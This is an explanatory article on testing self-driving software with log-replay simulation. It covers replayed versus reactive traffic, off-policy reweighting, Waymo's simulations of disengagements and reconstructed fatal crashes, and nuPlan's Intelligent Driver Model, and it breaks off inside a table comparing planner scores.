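# Log-replay simulation with reactive agents: testing AI systems that act among other actors

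## Recorded drives as tests, and where a recording stops being valid

Log-replay simulation tests software that has to act among other actors. A tester takes the record of a real episode, replaces one participant with new software and computes what the software would have done. The practice is most developed in self-driving cars, where the episode is a stretch of driving and the other actors are drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Developers of language models have recently adopted it, replaying recorded conversations with models they have not yet released. The record fixes what everyone else did, which makes the test repeatable but limits what it can show, because people in traffic act partly in response to the vehicles near them.

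### What a log contains and why developers replay it

A driving log contains camera images, laser and radar measurements, and the messages that the parts of the driving software send one another. The car's perception software turns the sensor data into a list of tracked objects, and many tests use only that list and a map of lanes and crossings. In *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021), a traffic simulator from Lyft's self-driving division, one moment of a log consists of the position, rotation, size and speed of every road user nearby. *Analyzing and Enhancing Closed-loop Stability in Reactive Simulation* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same variables and updates them ten times a second.

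A replay simulator takes little work to build because the planner, the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, runs the same way whether its list of objects comes from live sensors or from a file. An unsigned explainer, *How autonomous vehicle simulation works*, gives this as the reason a new company would build a replay simulator first, since its engineers would have to redirect some messages rather than model a city.

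The main attraction of recorded drives is that they make tests repeatable. Road testing takes thousands or even millions of miles, as Bergamini and colleagues point out, and no two versions of the software ever meet the same situation. Replaying a log puts each version in the same situation, so if last month's version stops for a cyclist and this month's does not, the difference comes from the software.

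In log replay, the other actors do exactly what they did in the log, whatever the system under test (the software being evaluated) does. In *MIXSIM*, Suo, Wong and colleagues describe the self-driving industry as relying largely on replay without reactions, and researchers still use it too. *TreeIRL* (2025) presents a planner for city driving and tests it on more than 7,000 replayed scenarios, which total about 40 hours of driving by human experts in Las Vegas. The paper has a good reason for using replay, which is that recorded road users behave like humans by definition, while simulated ones may not.

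A log limits the tester to the recorded timing. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) wanted to test how planners handle vehicles that emerge from behind an obstruction. They searched 33,648 logs, but direct replay produced only three conflicts that met their conditions.

### Open and closed loops, replayed and reactive traffic

Two separate choices define a test of this kind, though the literature often conflates them. The first is whether the output of the system under test affects the simulation. In an open-loop test, the tester scores the output against the log, and the next moment comes from the log regardless of the output. In a closed-loop test, the simulator executes the output, so a decision to brake slows the vehicle and changes what the planner receives next. The second choice is whether the surrounding traffic follows the log or the tester replaces the recorded actors with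 simulated counterparts. A counterpart is reactive if its behaviour depends on what the system under test does.

The simplest combination is open-loop testing with replayed traffic. The planner receives a second or so of recorded history and proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures how far it is from the path the human drove. These tests are fast, but they hide any error that builds up, because each new frame puts the vehicle back on its recorded course. A planner that drifts slightly to the left every second gets a small error each time, but on a road it would end up in the next lane. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that earlier work found no reliable correlation between these distance errors and closed-loop driving scores.

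The *TreeIRL* test is closed-loop with replayed traffic, so the planner steers the simulated vehicle but the other road users cannot respond to it. *SimNet* is closed-loop with reactive traffic, because a neural network moves each neighbouring vehicle one step at a time based on the test vehicle's current position. Reactive traffic in an open-loop test makes little sense, because the planner's output never reaches the simulated road and the traffic has nothing to react to.

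Terminology in this literature is not stable. Suo and colleagues call the industry's usual practice "non-reactive open-loop replay". Eisemann, Neis and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature because "resimulation", a common name for replaying recordings through driving software, has no exact definition. A single test can also be open-loop for one part of the software and closed-loop for another. *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements*, from the simulation vendor Applied Intuition, describes a test in which recorded sensor data runs through the perception software in open loop and the planner then drives in closed loop. The tool has to correct the perception output before it reaches the planner, because the simulated vehicle is no longer where the sensors were during the recording.

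### The two update rules

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, a benchmark for simulated traffic, write a closed-loop simulation as two rules that run side by side. In slightly simplified notation:

$$x_{t+1} = p(M, h_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = q(M, h_t)$$

Here $x$ is the state of the test vehicle, $y$ the state of everyone else and $M$ the map. The history $h_t$ holds the logged states from before the simulation started and all the simulated states since. At each step, the system under test $p$ and the simulator $q$ both compute their next states, which then join the history. Repeating this produces a rollout, one simulated continuation of the episode. In *ReactSim-Bench* a rollout lasts eight seconds at ten steps a second, or 80 steps.

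Log replay is the special case in which $q$ ignores the history and returns the recorded state $y^{\text{log}}_{t+1}$. As long as the system under test repeats the recorded actions, the simulated scene matches the real one, and the log's next step shows what real people did in that scene. If the system first departs from the recorded actions at step $k$, everything the log supplies from step $k+1$ onward is a response to a scene that differs from the simulated one.

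Some of it may still be right. A driver two streets away would have done the same in any case. But the log holds a single course of events, and nothing in it tells the tester which road users the change would have affected. So replay comes with a guarantee only where the new software behaves like the old, and a tester who was sure of that would hardly need the test. (Even exact repetition need not earn full marks. *Dash2Sim* (2026) puts the log-replay score on a hard subset of nuPlan, a public planning benchmark, at 85, presumably because human drivers do not satisfy every scoring rule either.)

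The growing difference between the simulated episode and the log is called divergence. A vehicle that drives 1 m/s slower than it did in the recording is one metre behind after a second and eight metres behind at the end of an eight-second rollout. Applied Intuition warns that closed-loop re-simulation can become inaccurate when the behaviour departs too far from the original drive. *Using Divergence to Conduct Log-Based Simulations* (2021), a patent application published by the European Patent Office, describes a test based on divergence. The tester compares the simulated vehicle with the logged one and starts a timer when they diverge. The software passes if a specified kind of event does not occur before the timer runs out. This restricts the result to the period just after the vehicles diverge, when the recording has had less time to become inaccurate, but the recorded drivers still do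 not react to the simulated vehicle.

### A false collision and a hidden fault

Take two cars, one behind the other, both travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with 24 m between them. In the log the front car, which is the test vehicle, kept its speed. The new software brakes it at 3 m/s². The replayed rear car continues at 15 m/s, as recorded. After $t$ seconds the gap is

$$g(t) = (24 + 15t - 1.5t^2) - 15t = 24 - 1.5t^2.$$

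The gap between the cars is 18 m after two seconds, 10.5 m after three, and zero after four. By then the front car has slowed to 3 m/s, so the rear car hits it at a closing speed of 12 m/s, a serious crash.

The crash results from the rear driver doing nothing for four seconds after the brake lights come on ahead, not from the software's decision to brake. That inaction is an artefact of replay, since the recorded driver held a steady speed because the car in front did. If the rear driver reacts after one second and brakes at the same 3 m/s² as the car in front, the rear car stops 9 m short. With equal braking, any reaction time under 1.6 seconds avoids contact. A replayed collision does not show whether the new software had a good reason to brake.

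Discarding every collision from behind would be the wrong way to fix this, as results from *SimNet* show. Bergamini and colleagues trained a planner to drive by imitating human drivers, then ran it once among replayed traffic and once among reactive traffic.

| Errors of the same planner | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Side collisions | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collisions | 60 | 2 |
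| Passiveness | 32 | 124 |

A review of each of the 60 rear collisions found two kinds. In some, the planner was driving a little slower than the human had, and the replayed car behind did not adjust. In others, the planner had stayed put at a green light, which is a real fault, and the replayed car behind drove into it. Both kinds of collision disappear once the following car can brake, and the real fault is then correctly recorded as passiveness.

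The opposite error is harder to notice because the test passes. Suppose that in the log a human driver signals and edges toward the next lane, and a driver in that lane slows to open a gap. The new software, driving in the human's place, changes lanes abruptly at the same moment without signaling. The gap still opens in replay because the other car repeats its recorded response to the human driver, so the test shows a smooth merge even though the software cut in without warning.

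Bergamini and colleagues found a real instance of this. Passiveness rose from 32 cases to 124, an increase larger than the total number of rear collisions, so relabelled collisions could not explain all of it. Their planner did not start at an intersection while the vehicles around it stood still. In its training data, neighbouring vehicles usually moved off at about the same time as the human driver, and the planner had learned to treat their movement as the cue to start, an error that researchers call causal confusion. Under log replay, the neighbours always moved off when they had in the recording, and the planner followed them. Reactive neighbours did not provide the cue, so the planner kept waiting.

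The figure of 124 is probably not a good estimate of how often the planner would freeze on a real road. The simulated neighbours had also learned by imitation, and the researchers confirmed that they had the same weakness, so some of these cases may be standoffs in which each side waits for the other. It still seems well established that the planner can freeze and that replay hid this.

### Why reweighting the logs does not solve the problem

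Off-policy evaluation is a statistical alternative that needs no simulated drivers. It estimates how a new decision rule would perform from data that an older rule produced. With enough logs, the recorded vehicle must have braked in some of them, and those logs contain real reactions to braking, so off-policy evaluation gives them more weight.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) worked out the method for advertisements on Microsoft's Bing search engine. They first explain that plain replay is valid only when the tester knows every causal dependency on the paths between what is changed and what is measured. An image classifier meets this condition because the picture stays the same whatever label the classifier gives it. An advertising system does not, because its results depend on users, and the tester doesn't fully know how they will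 respond. A car in traffic does not meet the condition either.

Where replay fails, they reweight. The estimate of what a new system would have achieved is

$$\hat{Y}^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\omega_i)\, w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{P^{*}(\omega_i)}{P(\omega_i)}.$$

Each $\omega_i$ is a recorded episode, and $\ell(\omega_i)$ is the quantity of interest, for instance 1 if there was a collision and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the episode's probability under the new system, $P^{*}$, divided by its probability under the old one, $P$. If the old software braked in 10% of such scenes and the new software brakes in 40%, each recorded scene with braking counts four times and each scene without it counts two thirds. The unknown probabilities of how other people respond appear in both $P^{*}$ and $P$, so they cancel, leaving only the system's own choice probabilities, which the developer can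 know.

This worked on Bing, where the team multiplied a threshold that decides which advertisements appear prominently by a random factor, gathered 22 million result pages over five weeks, and estimated what a different threshold would have done. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages with the threshold about 18% lower. But the team asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions" to the change, so they left out longer-term responses by assumption and in effect treated each page view as an episode with one decision.

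This success depended on two things that driving lacks. The first is recorded examples of the new action. If the old software never braked in a given situation, $P$ is zero and the weight is undefined. Bottou and colleagues conclude that the data must come from active randomization, as theirs did. A car would therefore have to brake or swerve at random occasionally in public traffic to learn how people respond.

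The second is brevity, because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the old software brakes with probability 0.25 at each step and the new one with probability 0.5. A log in which the vehicle brakes at ten steps in a row has a ratio of 2 at each step, so its weight is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. It counts as much as a thousand ordinary recordings, yet the old software would produce it about once in a million tries. A collection of ten thousand logs will almost certainly contain no such episode, and if one does appear, it may dominate the estimate.

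A rule of thumb for estimating how many unweighted logs would carry the same information is to divide the number of logs by the average squared weight. In this example, that average is about 18 after ten steps, so a thousand logs carry roughly as much information as 56 unweighted ones. After the 80 steps of an eight-second rollout, the average squared weight is about ten billion.

The example is not unusual. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of recorded episodes needed can double with every added step, and that a popular variant with lower variance has the same problem. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the product by comparing how often each system visits a given situation on average, but those frequencies are difficult to estimate when all the data comes from the old system. For some other refinements,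 Liu, Bacon and Brunskill's *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) found no guarantee of lower variance over runs of finite length. Bottou and colleagues drop the samples with extreme weights and bound what the missing part could have contributed. On a long drive, most of what the new system would do may fall in the missing part, which makes the bound too wide to be useful.

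So the tester has to supply the reactions missing from the logs by choosing a $q$ that uses the history, even just a car-following rule that makes the rear car brake. This reduces realism, and *SimNet* gives an early measure of how much. When the test vehicle kept exactly to its recorded path, the simulated road users were on average 2.99 m from their recorded positions after five seconds, compared with 0 m for replayed ones. When the researchers put a stationary car in front of a moving one, the simulated driver avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, and the replayed driver in none.

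## Waymo's re-runs of disengagements and reconstructed crashes

Short simulations leave less room for error because testers have to invent fewer seconds of human behaviour. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has based much of its published safety evidence on these simulations. Its engineers take a real event, put their software in control before the critical moment and simulate what follows.

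### After a safety driver takes over

In much of Waymo's testing on public roads, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and can take over at any time. These takeovers, called disengagements, protect people, but the log then records the operator's driving, so it doesn't show what the software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) explains how Waymo works this out.

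The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the software and computes the path the software would have taken. Waymo compares this path with the recorded positions of other road users. If the simulated car overlaps with one of them, Waymo replaces that road user's recorded movements after the takeover with a model of how people react to a surprise. The modelled driver carries on for a response time, then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo has different models for trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, calibrated on data from real collisions and near-collisions.

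Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the person won't cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the car behind never has to brake. In the first simulation, the software keeps slowing but the car behind still doesn't brake, which produces a false rear-end collision. In the second, the car behind has a modelled driver, who brakes. Schwall and colleagues argue that such models are feasible because they cover only a few seconds, when what a person could do depends mostly on response time and the ability to brake or swerve.

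Waymo also ran the software version that was in the car at the time of each disengagement, not the latest one. Its engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve the newer software, so that version's results on the same events would have been misleadingly good.

The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona. Nearly all of these were driven in 2019 with an operator on board, and 65,000 were driven with nobody behind the wheel. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, which the paper adds to 18 actual ones for a total of 47. The total includes trivial events, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. Eight of the 47 contacts set off an airbag in one of the vehicles or would have done so, and five of those eight were simulated.

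| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist runs into the car | 1 | 2 |
| One vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

The operators probably explain most of the difference between the two columns. An alert operator can brake for a driver who ignores a stop sign, so that collision happens only in simulation, but can do little about a car approaching from behind at a red light. In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo. The reaction models may also contribute to the difference. Each gives a single fixed response to a given situation, so the simulation has no following driver who is looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues concede that a distracted driver could have turned some of the simulated misses into collisions.

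Waymo's assumptions about the other driver can also affect the simulated outcome. In the head-on event, a car driving in the wrong lane came toward the Waymo vehicle late at night. In simulation, the software stopped the Waymo vehicle, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo kept the other car on its recorded path because it assumed the driver was badly impaired or tired. A modelled driver who reacted normally might have prevented the collision, so the assumption counted against Waymo.

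### Sorting real collisions from artefacts

*Collision Evaluation for Log-Based Simulations* (Nygaard, McCarthy and Stout, 2022), a Waymo patent, turns this substitution into a general test procedure. The tester first runs an ordinary log replay, and the software passes if it avoids collisions and near misses. If it collides with another road user, the tester repeats the run with a reactive agent in that road user's place. If the collision disappears, it was probably an artefact of the recording; if it persists, an engineer reviews it. If the software collides with a different road user in the second run, the tester replaces that one as well, and continues in this way up to a preset number of replacements.

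The patent gives reasons not to replace every recorded road user with a simulated one at the start. The software may perceive simulated road users perfectly, which would hide faults in its perception. A simulated driver may also be polite where the recorded driver was aggressive.

The procedure is good at removing false collisions but much weaker at finding hidden ones, because only a collision or near miss triggers the second run. The smooth merge described earlier, where the recorded driver opened a gap for someone else, would not trigger it. The disengagement simulations have the same weakness, since Waymo models a reaction only where paths overlap. Even when a collision disappears in the second run, the software may still be at fault, as the planner that sat still at a green light showed.

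The patent describes a partial remedy. When the simulated vehicle brakes sharply, swerves within its lane or partly leaves it, the tester can rerun the scene with an extra reactive road user at that spot. A manoeuvre that was harmless only because the road was empty may then end in a collision.

Applied Intuition also suggests re-running stretches of log in which nobody took over, as a check on the simulator. The software was driving throughout, so the simulated car should do what the real one did. This can expose errors in the simulated vehicle, but it cannot test the reaction models because nothing in the re-run gives other road users a reason to react differently.

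### Fatal crashes with one driver replaced

Even 6.1 million miles is far too little driving to measure how often a system is in severe crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that measuring the rate of fatal crashes could take more than 10 billion miles. The researchers therefore started with crashes that human drivers had already had. They identified all 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a city in Waymo's Phoenix service area, and obtained usable records for 91.

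An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, diagrams, photographs and witness statements, and sometimes from surveillance footage or a vehicle's data recorder. The firm did not know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them. For each crash, it produced one set of positions and speeds for the seconds before impact. The team excluded crashes that involved motorcycles or heavy vehicles, or that happened on roads Waymo's software could not drive, which left 72. It then replaced one driver at a time. In 52 simulations this was the initiator, whose unexpected action began the sequence, and in 39 it was the responder, who had to deal with that action.

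Replacing the original driver with the software can change when the car reaches a junction. If the original driver approached at 65 mph on a 45 mph road, a car that keeps to the limit from 200 metres away arrives about three seconds later, when the other vehicle may be gone. The software would then get credit for avoiding a crash it never faced. To prevent this, the team worked out where the software would drive if the other vehicle were absent, and set the start so that the two would still meet. They began each run with the other vehicle out of sensor range and let the software react as it normally would. They ran every case five times and counted the worst result.

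When the software took the initiator's place, it avoided all 52 crashes without any emergency manoeuvre. This result is weaker than it looks because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic, and software that obeys the signals and holds its lane will not repeat those mistakes. Most human drivers would not have made them either, since the sample includes only cases where someone made a rare error. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that crash records cannot contain errors that only software makes.

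The responder's role is the more informative test.

| Conflict, with the software as responder | Cases | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Another vehicle hits from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Scanlon and colleagues put the overall share of avoided crashes at 82%. In 20 of the 32 cases, the software needed no hard braking or sharp steering, which suggests that it slowed early. In the four crashes that the software only made less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path at the last moment. The impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph in one crash, but only from 43 to 35 mph in another.

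The three crashes that did not change were all rear-end collisions in which the software was driving the front car. One car was waiting at a red light, another was just moving off after the light turned green, and the third was travelling at a constant speed. In each case the software did much the same as the human had. Better driving in the front car changes little because the driver behind controls the gap and the closing speed. A car waiting at a red light could escape only by moving into the junction, and only if it detected the danger in time.

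In all these runs the other party never reacts, even if the real person did. Scanlon and colleagues call this conservative, since drivers often react before an impact. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) supports this with data showing that in real crashes, vehicles increasingly brake as the collision approaches. In most conflicts, the software's task would be easier if the other party braked.

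In one of the reconstructed head-on crashes, the software braked and let the oncoming car pass in front of it. This worked because the other car held its course. A real driver might have braked or steered back at the last moment and ended up in the way. The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, so nobody was following closely when the software slowed down.

### A careful human driver as the yardstick

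Doing better than a driver who had a fatal crash is a low standard, so Waymo also puts a model of an attentive human driver into the same conflict and compares the results.

The difficult part is deciding when such a driver would react. In a post on its response-time model, Waymo (2022) explains that drivers brake or steer once events violate their expectations, so the response time depends on how the situation unfolds. Older methods did not account for this and tended to predict responses too late in sudden conflicts and too early in slow ones. Waymo calls its earlier reference model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. In its account of collision avoidance testing, Waymo (2022) reports that its software consistently matched or outperformed NIEON.

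*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) applies this kind of comparison to more than 13,000 scenarios. In one example, a software release braked earlier than its predecessor but had more simulated collisions. The paper counts only one additional collision when measuring against the reference model, partly because the software's new behaviour also changed when the modelled human began to evade. This makes two releases harder to compare, since the reference changes with the software. Waymo accepted the release because it was more cautious and still met the criteria.

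In 2026 Waymo and Delft University of Technology published a fuller model, which Waymo calls the Reference Driver. NIEON mainly predicts when a person reacts, while the Reference Driver also selects between braking and swerving and can revise that choice. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) bases the model on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep surprise low.

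The modelled driver estimates distance and speed from how large the other vehicle looks and how fast it appears to grow, and cannot detect very slow growth. It predicts many paths the other vehicle might take and favours those that follow the rules of the road, until the other vehicle breaks them. It keeps its current plan while things go roughly as expected. Each sign of trouble adds to a running total of surprise, and when the total reaches a threshold, the model considers a limited number of new plans. It picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, a score that penalises likely collisions, hard braking and leaving the lane, and rewards plans that would reduce uncertainty. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other adds 0.2 seconds.

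The researchers compared the model with people in three situations. In the first, a car ahead brakes suddenly. Over 896 simulations, the model's response times rose with the distance to the car in front, as people's do in a meta-analysis of human braking. The second used data from a driving simulator in Leeds, where an oncoming car cut into the participant's lane at one of three angles. Each angle had 21 or 22 participants. Most participants avoided a crash at the steep and shallow angles. At the middle angle, which left no clear way out, most participants crashed, as did the model in 82.3% of its runs.

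The third situation is the best evidence because the researchers had hand-tuned the model's parameters to fit the first two and did not adjust them again. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right into the participant's lane without yielding, either starting from the stop line or coming through without slowing. The researchers used 26 first responses for each version. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the participants, the model avoided most collisions in the first version and often crashed in the second.

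Changing parts of the driver model can easily make it an unfair benchmark, because software that does worse than the altered model might still do better than any real driver. Without the gradual build-up of surprise, the modelled driver reacted at once and avoided every collision in the harder version of the junction test, which the participants did not. Allowing it to consider ten times as many plans cut its crash rate at the middle angle in the Leeds scenario from 82.3% to 51.6%.

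The model also outperforms real drivers in some cases. About a tenth of the participants in the harder junction test crashed without any visible reaction, possibly because they were distracted, and the model leaves out such lapses. That suits a benchmark for careful driving, but it makes the model too attentive to represent ordinary traffic accurately. The other vehicle in these tests followed a fixed course whatever the participant did, so the results show how well the model responds to such a vehicle, but not how two modelled drivers would respond to each other.

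### When the simulated driver reacts too well or too badly

A wrong assumption about reactions can have a large effect. In the earlier example, two cars are 24 metres apart at 15 m/s, and the front one brakes at 3 m/s². Schumann and colleagues' model took 1.4 seconds to respond in one run at the same speed and almost the same gap, though with harder braking ahead. If the driver behind takes 1.4 seconds and then also brakes at 3 m/s², the cars stop three metres apart. If the driver takes two seconds, the rear car hits the front one at 6 m/s.

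Suppose that nine drivers in ten respond after 1.4 seconds and the tenth after two. When the software brakes for no reason, a test that always uses 1.4 seconds never shows a collision, while one that always uses two seconds shows a collision every time. The true rate is one in ten, and only a test that draws from the whole range of drivers would measure it. Schwall and colleagues mention this option but set it aside as more complex.

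*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls correctly understanding how people would have reacted critical to deciding whether a collision would have happened. But outsiders have few ways to check Waymo's predictions of those reactions. The company wrote the software, ran the simulations and published the results, and the reaction models in the disengagement study are proprietary. Four of the seven people who wrote the Reference Driver paper work at Waymo, but Waymo (2026) has released the research code for that paper's model under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can test it against new data.

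### Crash rates on the road

Real crash rates don't depend on modelled reactions, and Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles without operators to allow some comparisons with human drivers. The most independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Its main result, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), was 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million driverless miles. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*.

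The institute also had to estimate which incidents would have been reported if a person had been driving, because companies must report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Its researchers judged that only 22% of the 736 incidents they reviewed, from several companies, would have reached the police. They also relied on mileage that Waymo had volunteered. The benchmark is the average driver, which includes drunk and tired drivers, so a system could pass this test and still do worse than the Reference Driver.

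ConsumerAffairs reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though on a small sample. Results from simulations of crashes in Chandler may therefore not hold for other cities.

Waymo's own figures also show fewer injury crashes than the company's human benchmark. *Data*, an Arizona news report, gives 0.58 per million miles in Phoenix through December 2025, against 1.98 for the benchmark. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a stronger claim by the company. The Arizona report also describes a death that resembles the crashes the software could not change in simulation. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him.

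These figures support the view that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers do, but they do not confirm the simulations. A crash rate depends on both how often a car gets into conflicts and how well it handles them, while the reconstructed crashes mostly test the handling. The disengagement study is closer to a forecast that could be checked against road data. Its 47 actual and simulated contacts amount to about 7.7 per million miles, an estimate of how often the 2019 software would have been involved in a contact without a human to take over. Testing that estimate would require counting every contact in later driverless operation, even a pedestrian walking into a parked car, and allowing for seven years of software changes. The IIHS rate leaves out most of those contacts.

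## nuPlan: the same planners tested among replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

Outsiders can check only some of Waymo's reaction models, but nuPlan is a public benchmark, and many researchers test planners on it. It simulates 15 seconds of driving per scene. Anyone can run the same planner through the same scenes with different traffic, which gives fairly direct evidence of how much the planner's score depends on the simulated drivers around it.

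### The recordings, the tests and the score

The robotaxi developer Motional built nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*. nuPlan contains 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Human operators drove throughout so that planners trained on the data would not copy the behaviour of other driving software. The team left out night driving and heavy rain because both would have degraded the perception data. Software searched the recordings for 73 types of scene, such as left turns and busy pick-up areas. The comparisons below use 14 of these types.

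nuPlan offers three tests. The open-loop test measures how far the planner's path is from the human driver's path over the next three, five and eight seconds. The other two are closed-loop. In the non-reactive one, all other road users follow the log. In the reactive one, the other vehicles start from their recorded positions and speeds and then follow a rule.

Both closed-loop tests use the same score:

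$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers $m_i$ lower the score for serious failures. A planner that causes a collision with another road user, leaves the drivable area or makes almost no progress scores zero for the scene, and driving against the traffic can halve the score or reduce it to zero. The second factor is a weighted average of four measures: keeping enough time to a possible collision (weight 5), progress compared with the human driver (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A planner that fails only on comfort scores 14/16, or 0.875. Most papers multiply the score by 100.

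nuPlan does not blame the planner when another vehicle hits it from behind. The false rear-end collision in the two-car example would therefore cost nothing, even in replayed traffic. Nor would a real one, so a planner that brakes hard for no reason and then drives on loses at most some comfort and progress.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The rule that moves the cars in the reactive test is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, a study of traffic jams on German motorways from 2000. The rule computes a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead, and the rate $\Delta v$ at which the car is closing that gap:

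$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, $a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap $s^*$ includes $s_0$, the distance drivers keep in standing traffic, and the distance the car covers in the time gap $T$. On an empty road the last term in the bracket disappears, and the car accelerates until it approaches $v_0$. That term grows as the vehicle ahead gets closer, until the car brakes.

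The last part of $s^*$ makes the car brake early for slower traffic. A car approaching a stationary obstacle needs a deceleration of $v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. At high closing speeds, the rule brakes at roughly the square of that deceleration divided by $b$. With $b = 2$ m/s², a car at 15 m/s that is 75 m from the obstacle needs 1.5 m/s² and brakes at about 1.1 m/s². At 37.5 m, it needs 3 m/s² and brakes at about 4.5 m/s². The simulated driver brakes gently when there is plenty of room and harder than necessary in an emergency, which reduces the deceleration it needs for the remaining distance.

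The two cars from the earlier example can now interact. Both travel at 15 m/s, 24 m apart, and the rear car follows the rule with $v_0 = 20$ m/s, $T = 1.2$ s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $a = 1.5$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s². At equal speeds the desired gap is $2 + 15 \times 1.2 = 20$ m, so the acceleration is

$$1.5\left[1 - 0.316 - (20/24)^2\right] \approx -0.02 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

and the rear car practically holds its speed. Then the front car brakes at 3 m/s². After one second it is down to 12 m/s, and if the rear car has not yet slowed, the gap is 22.5 m and $\Delta v$ is 3 m/s. The desired gap grows to $20 + 45/(2\sqrt{3}) \approx 33$ m, and the acceleration becomes

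$$1.5\left[1 - 0.316 - (33/22.5)^2\right] \approx -2.2 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

In a full simulation the rear car starts to slow immediately, so after one second it is braking at only about 1.3 m/s². It is braking at about 3 m/s² by the time the front car stops, and it stops about two metres behind the front car. The replayed car hit the front car at a closing speed of 12 m/s.

The rule has no response time, so the simulated driver always responds at the next step, with no lapses in attention. Treiber and colleagues list the absence of accidents as one of the model's advantages. That is reasonable for a study of traffic jams, but in a safety test it hides the danger of needless braking.

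### What the rule leaves out

The rule controls only speed. Treiber and colleagues restricted their model to a single lane and to situations where lane changes don't matter. In nuPlan, each rule-based car follows the centre line of its lane and cannot swerve, change lanes or move over to let someone past.

The formula requires a vehicle ahead, so crossing and merging traffic needs an extra step. The simulator widens the car's planned path to the width of the car and treats the nearest object inside it as the leader. A vehicle about to merge from the side isn't in that path yet, so nuPlan can stretch the outlines of moving objects in proportion to their speed, which makes the simulated driver brake a little sooner. The result is something like yielding, but the rule doesn't account for right of way or negotiation. A simulated driver wouldn't open a gap in response to a turn signal, as the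 driver in the earlier example did.

Pedestrians and cyclists follow the log even in the reactive test. Karnchanachari and colleagues chose not to model them because their often uncooperative behaviour is hard to predict. A car-following rule would also have been a poor fit for someone who can stop, turn around or step off the kerb. As a result, the road users who are most easily hurt still don't react to the planner. If a pedestrian in the log waited for the human driver to pass, the replayed pedestrian will step out at the recorded moment, even if the new planner has slowed down and is only then reaching the crossing.

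### Imitating the human driver and driving well

In 2023, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared planners on nuPlan in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* and found that the open-loop and closed-loop tests ranked them very differently. These are some of their scores on 1,118 scenes:

| Planner | Open-loop | Replayed traffic | Rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
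| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
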